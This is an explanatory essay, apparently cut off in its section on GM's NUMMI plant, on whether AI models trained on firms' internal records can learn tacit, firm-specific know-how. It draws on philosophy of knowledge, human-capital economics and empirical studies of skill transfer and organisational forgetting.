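# Can AI models trained on a company's internal data capture its tacit know-how?

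## What is tacit knowledge, and when is it specific to one firm?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person or group uses but has not stated, and often could not state in full. Codified knowledge has been set down in words, rules, drawings or code that others can read. Every firm uses both. Companies now record much of what their staff do and can train AI models on those records, so the question of how much tacit knowledge can be learned from records of work, long discussed in philosophy and economics, has become a practical one.

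A support agent works for a company that sells kitchen appliances. The written policy allows refunds within thirty days, but she refunds a customer who writes on day 41 and turns down another who writes on day 33. She can explain that the first customer's mixer came from a batch the repair shop had complained about, and that the second customer sounded like someone who had bought the machine for one party. But she probably couldn't say what in the message gave her that impression. The ticket system records her decisions as two lines, one with the code "goodwill" and one with the code "outside policy". These lines are traces, which are records left by an action rather than descriptions of how to act. Together with the documents, messages, calls, logs, code and screen recordings that the firm keeps, they make up its internal data. Whether ten thousand such lines would let a model decide the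 next case as she would depends on what sort of knowledge she is using.

### Knowing how, and knowing more than one can tell

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing *that* something is the case (the refund window is thirty days) from knowing *how* to do something (handling a refund request well). He rejected the doctrine that an action is intelligent only because the person first considers a rule and then carries it out. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent can memorise and recite them all and still play stupidly, because he has to notice which maxim fits the position and see how to apply it. Another maxim about applying maxims would not help, since he would have to apply that one too. And if every intelligent act required an earlier intelligent act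 of considering a rule, that act would require another before it, and nobody could ever begin.

A company that tries to fix a new hire's refund decisions with a longer manual is in the same position as the chess player. Software developers had the same problem in the "expert systems" boom of the 1980s and 1990s, when they interviewed specialists and turned their answers into rules for a computer to follow. The sociologist Harry Collins, who has studied since the early 1970s how scientists pass on skills, blames this method for the programs' failures. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) lists "legitimate rule-breaking", of which the day-41 refund is an example, among the things that such programs could not understand.

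Ryle thought it always possible in principle to state why a skilled person tends to succeed, but that having this statement is not the same as having the skill. Philosophers still argue over whether these are two types of knowledge, and Snowdon set out to question the distinction in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, a later address with the same title as Ryle's. The company doesn't need to settle that dispute. It needs only the more modest point that even a perfect manual would not by itself produce a competent agent.

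Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, made the stronger claim that people know things they cannot tell. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may even have an entirely wrong theory of it. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) explained this by how attention works. A skilled person relies on many details while attending to the whole they make up, and cannot rely on a detail and attend to it at the same time. A batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball loses the stroke. Recognition works the same way. Any description of a friend's face fits millions of other people, yet we can pick him out at a glance. The British police of Polanyi's day needed a file of 550 facial features on slides to build a likeness, and even that was only one clue among others.

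Polanyi argued that people can teach a skill without being able to state all of it, because instruction always leaves a gap that pupils must close by their own effort. In closing it, he said, they discover what the teacher could not say. He accepted that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and that it may be possible to find out how cyclists balance, but people could cycle before anyone had found out.

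So "cannot tell" describes the person who has the skill, at the time she has it, and doesn't permanently limit what an observer with good records could work out. One of Polanyi's own anecdotes points this way. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied on the atomic bomb project, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice named Gold, and recognised him only after seeing a film of him walking about. Both the photographs and the film were records, but the film held more of what Fuchs relied on to recognise him.

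Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". The economist David Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, used the term "Polanyi's paradox" for the observation that people's tacit knowledge of how the world works often exceeds their explicit understanding of it. Autor thought this foretold much of the history of computerisation, since a programmer cannot write down a rule that nobody can state. Computer scientists were trying to get round the paradox by building machines that infer the rules from human examples, but he still judged the obstacles immense for work that calls for adaptability, common sense or creativity. He was writing before large language models. The economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, assume that AI acquires tacit knowledge and model how firms reorganise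 as a result.

### What nobody has written, and what nobody could write

Plenty of unwritten knowledge could be written down. The agent's tip about the bad batch of mixers, for example, would fit in a sentence. Collins's 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what keeps people from stating it.

**Relational** tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason", as Collins puts it in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. It stays tacit because someone is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to be told. His standard example comes from the 1970s, when he visited six of the seven British laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser. American laboratories already had it working, and written instructions were available, but no scientist managed to build one from written sources alone. Part of the trouble was a component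 called the top lead, which had to be short. Some builders got it right by copying an existing laser, without knowing that the length mattered.

The science educator Keith Taber thinks that knowledge someone has but hasn't mentioned isn't tacit at all. In *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, Taber (2013) argues that it is explicit for her and plain ignorance for everyone else. He seems right about the word, and such knowledge is easy for a company to capture, because somebody can ask her or find the message in which she already told a colleague. The philosopher Tim Thornton raises a different objection, about the laser. In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, Thornton (2013) asks in what sense anyone had knowledge that the length of the lead mattered if nobody knew that it did. Perhaps nobody had such knowledge. But careful measurements of the working lasers would still have included the short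 lead, so traces can hold things that no employee could have reported.

**Somatic** tacit knowledge belongs to the body. Polanyi worked out a formula for staying upright on a bicycle: a rider who tilts by an angle α must steer a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. No human rides by that formula, though a robot with much faster reactions might. Collins therefore thinks people can in principle make somatic knowledge explicit. Thornton finds this odd, since a robot in a laboratory changes nothing about what the cyclist knows. He is probably right about the cyclist, but a company that wants a job done cares more about the task than about the worker's state of mind, so Collins's view is the relevant one there. Ordinary office data will capture very little somatic knowledge. An inspection log can record that a weld passed but not how the welder's hand moved, so the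 firm would need video or motion sensors.

**Collective** tacit knowledge, as Collins defines it, belongs to a society or group, and individuals draw on it by living in the group. The rules of a language are a clear example. The publisher of his book describes balancing on a bicycle as somatic knowledge and finding one's way through traffic as collective. Collins also gives the example of a master baker. A machine could do much of the baker's work, but it could not judge how much variation in the finished loaf is acceptable. The refund agent's sense of when an exception is fair and when it is favouritism seems collective too, because the standard isn't hers alone. Collins says that nobody can make collective tacit knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", but adds that some genius may prove him wrong tomorrow.

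Taber argues that if people can detect the cues that tell them what a situation calls for, someone could in principle spell out those cues and program them into a machine. The social theorist Stephen Turner goes further in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013). He holds that a purely social account, in which people have capacities for understanding one another, explains everything that the "collective" part of tacit knowledge is supposed to explain. If he is right, the group has no separate store of knowledge that a firm might fail to record, only habits that its members have picked up from one another.

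Collins thinks language models come much closer to human socialisation than the old rule-based programs did, because they absorb language in bulk. But that language may leave out the conversations that collective tacit knowledge depends on. In a 2014 study, he sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. A physics professor had written it, and one respondent called it professionally done, but the group recognised it as fringe work and ignored it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and something about the style also made them doubt it. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that such judgements come mostly from spoken conversation inside closed groups of experts, which language models cannot or do not currently access.

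Collins and Thorne's argument is about what models have read, so better reasoning does not answer it. But it is much weaker against a model with access to a company's internal data than against one that has seen only public text. They treat emails and text messages between people who already know each other as a continuation of conversation, and a large company stores millions of these, sometimes along with its calls. It does not store what its staff settle over lunch. The three kinds of tacit knowledge mostly occur together, so a single decision does not fit neatly into one of them. The day-41 refund depended on a fact that someone could have typed into a form (the bad batch) and on a shared standard of fairness that nobody has ever written down.

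### General, industry and firm-specific skill

Whether know-how is hard to state is a separate question from whether it is useful at other firms. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard treatment of the second question in 1962. Becker (1994), in *Investment in Human Capital*, defines general training as training that raises a worker's productivity at least as much in other firms as in the firm that provides it. A machinist trained in the army is useful to steel and aircraft companies, and a doctor who interned at one hospital is useful at others. Specific training raises productivity more in the firm that provides it, and completely specific training is of no use anywhere else. Becker's examples of specific training include familiarising new employees with the organisation.

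The distinction settles who pays. In Becker's model the wage during training is

W = MP′ − (1 − a)C

where MP′ is what the trainee could have produced without the training, C is its total cost, and a is the share of the eventual return that the firm collects. With completely general skills a is zero. Rivals would bid a trained worker's wage up to her full worth, so the firm has nothing to collect, and she pays for everything by accepting a lower wage. If she could have produced 3,000 in a month and the month's training costs 1,000, she earns 2,000. If the skill is specific and the firm expects to collect 60 per cent of the return, she earns 2,600. Firms and workers split the cost of specific skills because either side loses its investment when they part. Becker quotes an older economist, Alfred Marshall, on the head clerk whose acquaintance with "men and things" is of no value outside the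 business. His departure might injure it by several times his salary, and he could probably not get half that salary anywhere else.

Becker argued that inventions need patents or secrecy to protect them, but property rights in skills are automatic, because nobody can use a skill without the permission of the person who has it. If a model learned a clerk's skill from his correspondence, others could use that skill without his permission.

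Industry skill falls between general and specific skill. It is worth about as much to a firm's direct competitors as to the firm itself, and little to anybody else. Becker treats all training as a mix of general and specific parts rather than giving industry skill its own class, and he notes that the proportions depend on the labour market as well as on the skill. An employer with almost no competition for its workers could treat nearly all its training as specific, because they have almost nowhere else to use it.

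A lot of firm-specific know-how is what the economist Friedrich Hayek called knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) gave examples such as knowing about a machine that is not fully used, knowing about a surplus stock that someone could draw on when supplies fail, and the shipper who earns a living from the half-filled journeys of tramp steamers. He was arguing against central planning. A planning board works from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location and quality and so discard details that a decision on the spot may depend on.

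A modern firm's logs are not statistics in that sense, because they record each transaction. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) use this point against Hayek in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They argue that detailed sales data, analysed at Walmart's headquarters, can now reverse the local shopkeeper's advantage, and they build a formal model of how that affects control. Their example of restocking ice cream may favour their argument, since a till records nearly everything that matters to that decision. Hayek's shipper probably heard about most of his cargoes by talking to people. Such knowledge also goes out of date quickly, and the tip about the mixers is useful for only a few weeks.

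Notice that hardly any of Hayek's examples are tacit. "The steamer leaves half empty on Thursday" is a sentence that anyone could write down. Tacit and firm-specific vary independently:

| | Codified | Tacit |
|---|---|---|
| **General** | Textbook bookkeeping | A surgeon's hand skill |
| **Industry** | A trade's technical standards | An underwriter's feel for a bad risk |
| **Firm-specific** | An internal product code | Knowing when to break this company's refund rule |

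Confusing tacit knowledge with firm-specific knowledge leads to bad guesses about advantage. Surgery is very hard to put into words, yet a rival hospital can hire the surgeon, and a model might learn the tacit side of a general skill from records that many organisations hold. An internal product code is useless to outsiders, but any clerk at the firm can look it up. A firm's internal data might be the only place to find traces of knowledge that is both tacit and firm-specific (the bottom right-hand cell).

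### Language models, training, fine-tuning and retrieval

A language model is a program that estimates which word or word fragment is likely to come next in a text, and writes by adding one after another. Its behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, a very large set of numbers. Training sets the weights by repeatedly comparing the model's guesses with the right answers and adjusting the weights to make better guesses more likely. A general model is one whose developer trained it mostly on public data and sells it to many customers. A company can bring its own knowledge to such a model in two basic ways. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as fifty thousand old support tickets. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged and uses software to look up relevant records, such as the refund policy and last week's note about the mixers,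 and add them to the model's input when it answers. Knowledge supplied at run time is in the context layer, and knowledge absorbed into the weights through training is in the parameter layer. Ide and Talamàs describe the contents of the parameters as tacit-like knowledge, "codifiable to machines but not humans". For example, a model fine-tuned on the agent's tickets might grant the same refunds she would, while the company still had no written rule to give the next person it hired.

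## Where does a firm's know-how sit: in records, people or routines?

When the refund agent leaves the appliance company, some of what she knows leaves with her and some stays in the ticket system. Some also lay in the habits that she, her colleagues and the repair shop had formed in dealing with one another. A model can learn directly from the ticket system, but it can learn about the rest only from the traces that people and their habits leave. The value of internal data therefore depends a good deal on how a firm's know-how is divided among records, people and routines.

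### Routines as memory and as truce

A routine is a repeated pattern of action that several people carry out together, such as taking a complaint, checking it with the repair shop and paying the customer. The economists Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, treated routines as the store of a firm's capabilities. They wrote that organisations "remember by doing". Each person on the support desk knows her own part and recognises the message from a colleague that tells her to start, so nobody has to know the whole sequence. Files and manuals help, but only people who already know the work can tell which file to open and what it means for a given case. People also forget a routine when they stop performing it, even if they still have the manual.

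Levitt and March (1988), who reviewed research on how organisations learn, observed that routines make "the lessons, but not the history" available to people who were not there at the time. A new agent learns to ring the repair shop before she turns down a customer with a broken mixer, but may never hear about the week of angry calls that started the habit. Internal data instead contains the history, ticket by ticket, and whoever trains a model on it hopes the model will work out the lessons.

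Nelson and Winter also describe a routine as a truce, though they give the idea only about five pages of their book. People in a firm want different things. The support manager wants more tickets closed per hour, the agents want time to deal with each customer properly, and the repair shop wants its faults charged to another department's budget. They rarely settle these conflicts, but they stop fighting about them as long as everyone keeps working roughly as before. People may then fiercely resist a small, sensible change because they see it as a breach of the truce, and a firm may keep a clumsy routine for years for fear of restarting the fight.

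The terms of a truce are hard to find in the records. Suppose the support desk has quietly agreed to pay for the repair shop's bad batches out of its goodwill budget. The tickets will show the code "goodwill" hundreds of times without showing that it stands for a concession. A model trained on those tickets might keep filing manufacturing faults under goodwill long after the two departments had fallen out.

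In *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (2003), Feldman and Pentland argued that routines can produce change, whereas most earlier writers saw them as a source of inertia. They distinguished two aspects of a routine. The *ostensive* aspect is the general pattern, roughly what the agents have in mind when they talk about "how we do refunds". The *performative* aspect consists of "specific actions, by specific people, at specific times and places". These actions vary a little each time. If an agent improvises a way to handle an odd case and it works, others copy it, and eventually the general pattern changes.

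A written procedure is somebody's attempt to describe the pattern in employees' minds, and it may have been wrong from the start. At the appliance company, the thirty-day refund policy is in one folder and the day-41 refund is in the ticket log. Where the two disagree, the log is better evidence of what the firm does, although it contains only the fields that the software makes agents fill in. No file contains the pattern itself, so a model would have to infer it from many performances, much as a new agent does.

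### What skilled people lose when they move

If know-how sat entirely in people, it would go wherever they went. Surgery should be a good example, since surgeons take their manual skill with them to any hospital. *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2003) tests this using data on every coronary bypass operation in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995, which covered more than 38,000 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. In an average quarter, about 30 per cent of these surgeons operated at two or more hospitals. Huckman and Pisano could therefore observe the same surgeon in different places at about the same time, without having to separate the effect of a move from the effect of another year's experience.

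In "The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance", recent practice seemed to help heart surgeons only at the hospital where they got it. The paper estimates how a patient's risk of dying in hospital varied with the number of bypasses the surgeon had done in the previous quarter, counting those at the same hospital separately from those elsewhere. It adjusts for how ill the patient was and for the past results of the surgeon and the hospital. Eighteen more operations at the same hospital (one standard deviation) were associated with a risk about 0.33 percentage points lower, compared with an average predicted risk of 1.8 per cent. Ten more operations at other hospitals (also one standard deviation) were associated with a risk 0.01 points lower, which is not statistically different from zero.

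Another possible explanation is that hospitals give their best nurses and anaesthetists to busy surgeons, who bring in a lot of money. Huckman and Pisano used a surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations as a rough measure of this influence. When they controlled for it, the benefit of local practice shrank by about a fifth but remained clear. However, the difference between the benefits of local and outside practice was now significant only at the 13 per cent level, which is weak. They concluded that familiarity with the hospital matters as well as influence, but they could not tell what kind of familiarity. It might be with particular nurses, the structure of the team or its routines. They also cite earlier work which found that well-practised surgical teams can operate with very little talk, so the most fluent teams may leave the least speech to record.

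The effect is modest, so most of a surgeon's skill probably goes with her from one hospital to another. By their estimate, an average surgeon who split her operations 60/40 between two hospitals could have cut her patients' death rate from 3.00 to 2.68 per cent by operating only at the main one.

Stock analysts, who write reports on the companies in one industry for investment banks and advise professional investors, seem to lose more when they change employers. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) covers 1,052 star analysts at 78 American banks from 1988 to 1996, all ranked among the best in their industry by the magazine *Institutional Investor*. An analyst who changes banks usually keeps the same industry, city and clients, so the bank is the main thing that changes. Performance fell by about 20 per cent on average after a move and had not recovered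 five years later, although 85 per cent of the people interviewed on Wall Street for the study believed that an analyst's performance did not depend on the bank.

Analysts' performance fell most when they left one of the six biggest banks for a smaller one. Those who moved between similar banks did worse for two years and then caught up with those who had stayed. A later journal article, *Can They Take It With Them?*, reports no significant decline among analysts who moved to more capable banks or who brought team-mates along.

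The ranking is an imperfect measure of know-how, because money managers vote on things like accessibility and service as well as the quality of analysts' forecasts. An analyst who moves to a bank with a weaker sales force could lose votes without knowing any less. Banks also tend to hire people at their peak, and some of them would have slipped anyway. That would not explain why those who took team-mates along held up, unless the analysts who can persuade a whole team to follow them are also the strongest, which is possible.

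One analyst who had left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank told Groysberg and colleagues that he spent three days getting information from a company that his assistant at Merrill would have got in under an hour. The new bank also lacked industry data that had been readily available to him at Merrill. That data was codified, and Merrill still had it after he left. The assistant probably knew whom to ring and how to ask, and that knowledge may or may not have left traces in her emails and phone records.

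Job moves are an awkward way to measure what team-mates contribute, because people choose when to move and whom to take. Deaths are a better test because they usually aren't chosen. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2015), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, linked American patents to tax records and studied 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. They paired each one with a living inventor born in the same year who had filed the same number of patent applications, then compared the co-inventors of the dead (about 14,000 people) with those of the living (about 13,000). Eight years after the deaths, the dead inventors' co-inventors were earning 4 per cent less than the comparison group, and their output of patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, was 15 per cent lower.

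Jaravel and colleagues ruled out disruption to the firm as a main cause of the damage by looking at coworkers who had never invented anything with the person who died, since disruption should have hurt them too. The losses were larger where the two inventors had worked closely together, and they mostly concerned inventions the pair would have made together. The gap also opened gradually over the eight years, whereas grief could explain a bad year or two. In the version published in 2018, they add that the value of a partnership came largely from experience and grew as the two kept working together. Baghai, Silva and Ye, in *Teams and Bankruptcy*, found something similar when firms failed. Inventors who depended on their teams went on to produce fewer and less influential patents, while those who moved to a new employer together became more productive.

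Jaravel and colleagues define this team-specific capital as skills, experience and knowledge that are useful only within one collaboration. A model that read every email between two inventors might learn a lot about their subject. But knowing how to work with one person is worth very little once that person has left, whoever holds that knowledge, so a firm would gain little by capturing it.

### Know-how built into the assembly line

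From the mid-1930s, the owners of the Horndal steelworks in central Sweden made no new investments in it for fifteen years, yet output per worker rose by about 2 per cent a year. Economists attributed this to learning by doing, meaning that people get better at a job by repeating it. A natural guess is that the workers themselves had become more knowledgeable and skilled.

The economists Steven Levitt, List and Syverson looked for a firm's know-how in a car plant (*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, 2013). The plant had just redesigned its cars and rearranged its assembly line, so everybody was starting again. The researchers tracked defects for about a year, and the average number per car fell by more than 80 per cent in the first eight weeks.

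Seven weeks after the first shift started, the company added a second one. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Syverson teaches, the newcomers had spent a week watching the first shift work. They were probably less experienced, because senior workers could choose their shift and mostly chose the first. Yet the second shift began with fewer defects than the first was then producing and stayed ahead all year. It should have begun with many if the know-how had been in the first shift's heads. When experienced workers were absent, defects rose only slightly. The same stations had problems on both shifts, although different people staffed them, which suggests that the cause lay in the process. Levitt and colleagues concluded that the workers had been the main channel for acquiring the knowledge but did not themselves retain most of it.

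Each team looked after five consecutive operations and wrote up any problems on a whiteboard. About every two weeks, managers visited and decided with the workers what to change, such as the layout of the tools or the order of the operations. By the time the second shift arrived, the line already included changes based on what the first shift had learned.

The workers' observations did pass through a written record, but the result was the placement of a tool rack, and someone who later read the plant's documents would not necessarily learn why the rack was there. The rack preserved the lesson without its history, as Levitt and March describe. The know-how was also narrow. When the plant introduced a second and then a third version of the car on the same platform, defects on each new version started very high again.

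The plant had made an unusual effort to get this result, with systems for measuring defects at hundreds of separate operations. Among office workers, software teams may come closest, since they log faults in a tracker and put the remedies into the code. On a support desk, nobody checks every fortnight why the agent refunded the customer on day 41 and then changes the procedure so that the next agent will do the same.

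### What technicians told each other

In the 1980s Xerox had detailed service manuals for its photocopiers, which led a technician through a series of tests to a known fault. This worked when the manual's writers had foreseen the fault. Julian Orr, an anthropologist at the company's Palo Alto research centre, was studying its repair technicians by 1984 and published his findings in 1996 as *Talking About Machines*. According to a Books in Progress account of his work, technicians solved the most baffling problems by talking, and the most instructive talk was "war stories", Orr's term for their stories about how they had dealt with particular machines.

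Technicians told these stories at lunch and during breaks, and also while working on a machine, typically when they knew many facts about it but had no diagnosis. In one case Orr recorded, the machine's error codes pointed to the wrong fault. The technician and a more senior specialist spent hours going over what each had seen on other machines until they had a story that fitted all the symptoms. A good war story included both the remedy and what had misled the last person, and colleagues who had not been there could learn from it.

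In Collins's classification, most of this was relational tacit knowledge, which could in principle be made explicit. The technicians put it into words every day, but they didn't write it down, and the company had no record of their lunch conversations.

Xerox later turned some of the stories into records. Its researchers had set out to build an expert system that would run on the technicians' laptops and diagnose faults. Whalen and Bobrow (2011), in *Communal knowledge sharing*, recall that the plan changed after the researchers went out to watch the technicians. Technicians needed help with problems that had no standard solution, for which they often had to invent one, rather than with problems already in the book. The project became Eureka, a shared collection of the technicians' own tips.

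destinationCRM's *Xerox's Field Techs Share Tips Globally*, an article in the trade press, gives results from a 1995 pilot in France. When technicians used Eureka to diagnose a problem, they saved an average of 5 per cent of their time and 5 per cent of the spending on parts. At more than a million service calls a month worldwide, that adds up. But it doesn't tell us how much of the technicians' know-how had gone into the tips, because the ones without Eureka could still ring a colleague.

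### Forgetting

Know-how that people keep up by practice should fade when the practice stops, and economists have tried to measure how quickly. They start from the learning curve, in which the labour needed to make one unit falls as the firm's stock of experience grows. To allow for forgetting, they let part of the stock disappear every month:

K = λK′ + q

Here K is this month's stock of experience, K′ is last month's, q is the number of units built in between, and λ is the fraction of the old stock that survives. If λ is 1, the firm forgets nothing, and its experience equals the total number of units it has ever built.

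Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, fitted a model of this kind to the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels of the Second World War. They estimated λ, the share of a yard's learning that lasts from one month to the next, at about 0.75. A year without production would therefore leave about 3 per cent (0.75¹²) of what a yard had learned. *Learning Curves in Manufacturing* (Argote and Epple, 1990) lists forgetting and staff turnover among the reasons why some plants improve much faster than others.

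The estimate that an organisation loses 97 per cent of its experience in a year is probably too high. Peter Thompson's 2007 paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used better data on the same ships and estimated a loss of roughly 4 to 6 per cent a month, which would leave around half after a year.

Lanier Benkard found something similar for aircraft. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) he studied Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. The company built about 250 of them between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s. The labour needed per plane fell steeply at first, as the learning curve predicts. When orders dried up in the mid-1970s, Lockheed cut production and the labour per plane rose again. An ordinary learning curve can't explain that rise, because it treats experience as something that only accumulates. Benkard estimated that about 39 per cent of the firm's experience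 disappeared each year. He allowed separately for the rate of production, because running a large factory slowly is expensive for other reasons. He also found that experience with the standard TriStar carried over only partly to a later version, much as happened with the new models in the car plant.

Staff turnover is one cause of lost know-how. López and Suñé, in *Turnover-induced Forgetting*, studied one firm in detail and found that its productivity could fall even while its total output kept growing. Each inexperienced recruit knew less than the average employee and so lowered the firm's average level of knowledge.

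The shipyards all worked from one standard design, and Lockheed presumably still had the TriStar's drawings after its layoffs, so most of what these firms forgot can't have been in the drawings. Fuller records might have slowed the loss, but only if they included what drawings leave out. A model's weights don't fade with disuse as a welder's skill does, but they can go out of date when the product changes. And if a firm has a model handle all its refund requests, its agents lose the practice that kept them good at refunds.

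### What share could records hold?

Nobody has measured directly what share of a firm's know-how its records contain. No measurement supports the claim, common in business writing, that 80 or 90 per cent of a company's knowledge is tacit. Companies that sell knowledge-management software publish surveys on the subject, often without a method that others could check. Employees' own estimates of how much of their expertise is undocumented are evidence only of what they believe.

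Know-how is hard to measure partly because it has no natural unit. The tip about the bad batch of mixers fits in one sentence, but no number of sentences would capture the agent's sense of fairness. Researchers have instead measured how far performance falls when a person loses an employer or a partner, or when a plant loses its experienced workers for a day. None of these studies took away the records, or gave a newcomer only the records, so the analysts' 20 per cent is not a measure of the share that no file could hold. Groysberg and colleagues also cite a study of 2,086 mutual fund managers that attributed 30 per cent of a fund's performance to the manager and 70 per cent to the institution, but that 70 per cent would include the institution's reputation and staff as well as any know-how it had.

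In the car plant, a whiteboard, a rearranged line and a week of watching were enough to pass on to other workers nearly everything the first shift had learned in seven weeks. If a firm has people write down each problem and then acts on it, a complete log of problems and changes could contain most of what they learned. But the analysts who changed banks with their team-mates left their old bank's files and systems behind and suffered no measurable loss. Either those files had not held much of what made the analysts good, or the new bank's files served as well. Either way, the old bank's records alone would not have been much of an advantage.

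The share of know-how held in records also depends on what a firm records. In 1984, Xerox had almost no record of its technicians' war stories. If the same technicians swapped them in a company group chat today, the firm would have a record of many of them without anyone setting out to document them, but it would still miss those told in person.

Someone could measure how much of the know-how for a single job sits in a firm's records. At the appliance company, they could set aside a thousand of the agent's past decisions, give every other record the firm holds to a newcomer who had never met her, and count how many of the thousand the newcomer decided as well as she had. Counting how often the two made the same decision would not be quite the right test, because some of her refunds were surely mistakes.

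## Why does know-how so often fail to transfer between sites?

Firms run a rough version of this test whenever they open a second site or start making an old product again. They hand over the documents and see whether the newcomers reach the old standard. The appliance company could run it by opening a second support desk in another city and sending it the refund policy and every past ticket. Researchers have mostly studied lasers, bombs, cars and chips, where failures are easier to see than a bad refund, which may never be noticed.

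### Building a laser from the literature

The gas laser that Collins studied in *The TEA Set* (1974) came from a Canadian defence laboratory, which had it running in 1968 and announced it in 1970. Collins reckoned that someone who had built one before could make the simplest version in a few days. Other laboratories had journal articles, drafts and internal reports to work from, but one of the Canadians told him that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Every laboratory that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or moved staff between the two. In four of the twelve links Collins traced, someone had spent a period at the other laboratory.

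In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains that a circuit diagram was no help with the top lead because it shows which parts connect but not how far apart they should be. Someone working from the diagram alone would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, which would make the wire to the top electrode too long. Someone who had been to another laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor up close to the electrode.

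Visits often failed too, because the hosts didn't know what to point out. One of the Canadians noticed, only because of his own earlier experience, that another laboratory's laser depended on an electrical property of its transformer that people at the time thought insignificant. Builders also insisted on things that didn't matter. One laboratory supplied equations for the electrodes' shape and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow them couldn't do the machining. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

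Business strategy researchers call this causal ambiguity, meaning that even the people who do something well cannot say which part of it matters. A longer manual is a poor remedy, since its writers may add more details like the banister rail and still leave out the lead.

Some of the knowledge the laboratories lacked was not tacit. The British universities saw each other as competitors, and researchers admitted to Collins that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The published instructions were also improving. A later article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American laboratory set out to build a laser from it, although it first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances. Collins accepted that his argument was unusually well served by a new experimental field, in which few people had learned the relevant skills as students.

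Such gaps can last much longer than the laser's did. Russian physicists measured the quality factor of sapphire (roughly, how long a crystal keeps ringing after it is set vibrating) about twenty years before anyone in the West managed to repeat the measurements in 1999. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached Western labs.

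### Nuclear weapons and a lost material

The Manhattan Project's physicists expected the hard part of building an atomic bomb to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi wrote in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. They added that Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

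MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, concluded that if countries stopped designing nuclear weapons, and no new generation of designers learned from the old one, the weapons would in a qualified sense become uninvented. The equations and drawings would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to do much of the inventing again. Part of their evidence comes from weapons designers' own recollections, which may be biased because designers have an interest in seeming hard to replace.

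Published physics can probably get a capable stranger as far as a bomb design, judging by an American experiment from the 1960s. The weapons laboratory at Livermore recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about bombs, gave them only unclassified material, and asked for a credible weapon design. They produced one, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts. But they never had to build anything, and it was engineering that had surprised Los Alamos, so the experiment leaves open how much further published physics would have taken them.

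Fogbank is a classified material used in the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it in the 1980s and then stopped. By the time the government wanted to refurbish the warheads, most of the people who knew the process had left and few records of it remained. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, engineers had a tentative process by March 2007, but the material had problems in the final tests. That September the responsible agency made Fogbank a major priority. Finding a method that worked took another year and $69 million, and the Navy received its first refurbished warhead nearly a decade after the programme began.

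Los Alamos published an explanation in 2009. The original raw material had contained an impurity that the product needed, and the modern plant's better cleaning removed it. The first makers had not known that the impurity mattered, so interviewing retired chemists would not have revealed this. A routine chemical analysis of the old raw material might have, if someone had kept the results. Engineers eventually worked this out by experiment.

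Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, takes a less gloomy view of the episode in *Curating the Stockpile*. Advocates of new warheads had used the loss of Fogbank to argue that the old ones could not be maintained. The group replies that the government needed only to give the work some emphasis. The group is right that the knowledge was recoverable, but the engineers could tell whether they had recovered it only because they had a test for the finished material.

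### What General Motors could photograph

In 1984 General Motors and Toyota began making cars together at NUMMI, a plant in Fremont, California, that GM had closed two years before. It had been one of GM's least productive plants, with absenteeism often above 20 per cent and more than 1,000 unresolved grievances. Toyota agreed to rehire the entire union leadership, and 99 per cent of the assembly workers were former Fremont employees or members of the union. Helper and Henderson (2014), in *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors*, report that NUMMI went on to match Toyota's Japanese plants in productivity and quality. Toyota evidently brought something to Fremont that did not depend on hiring different people.

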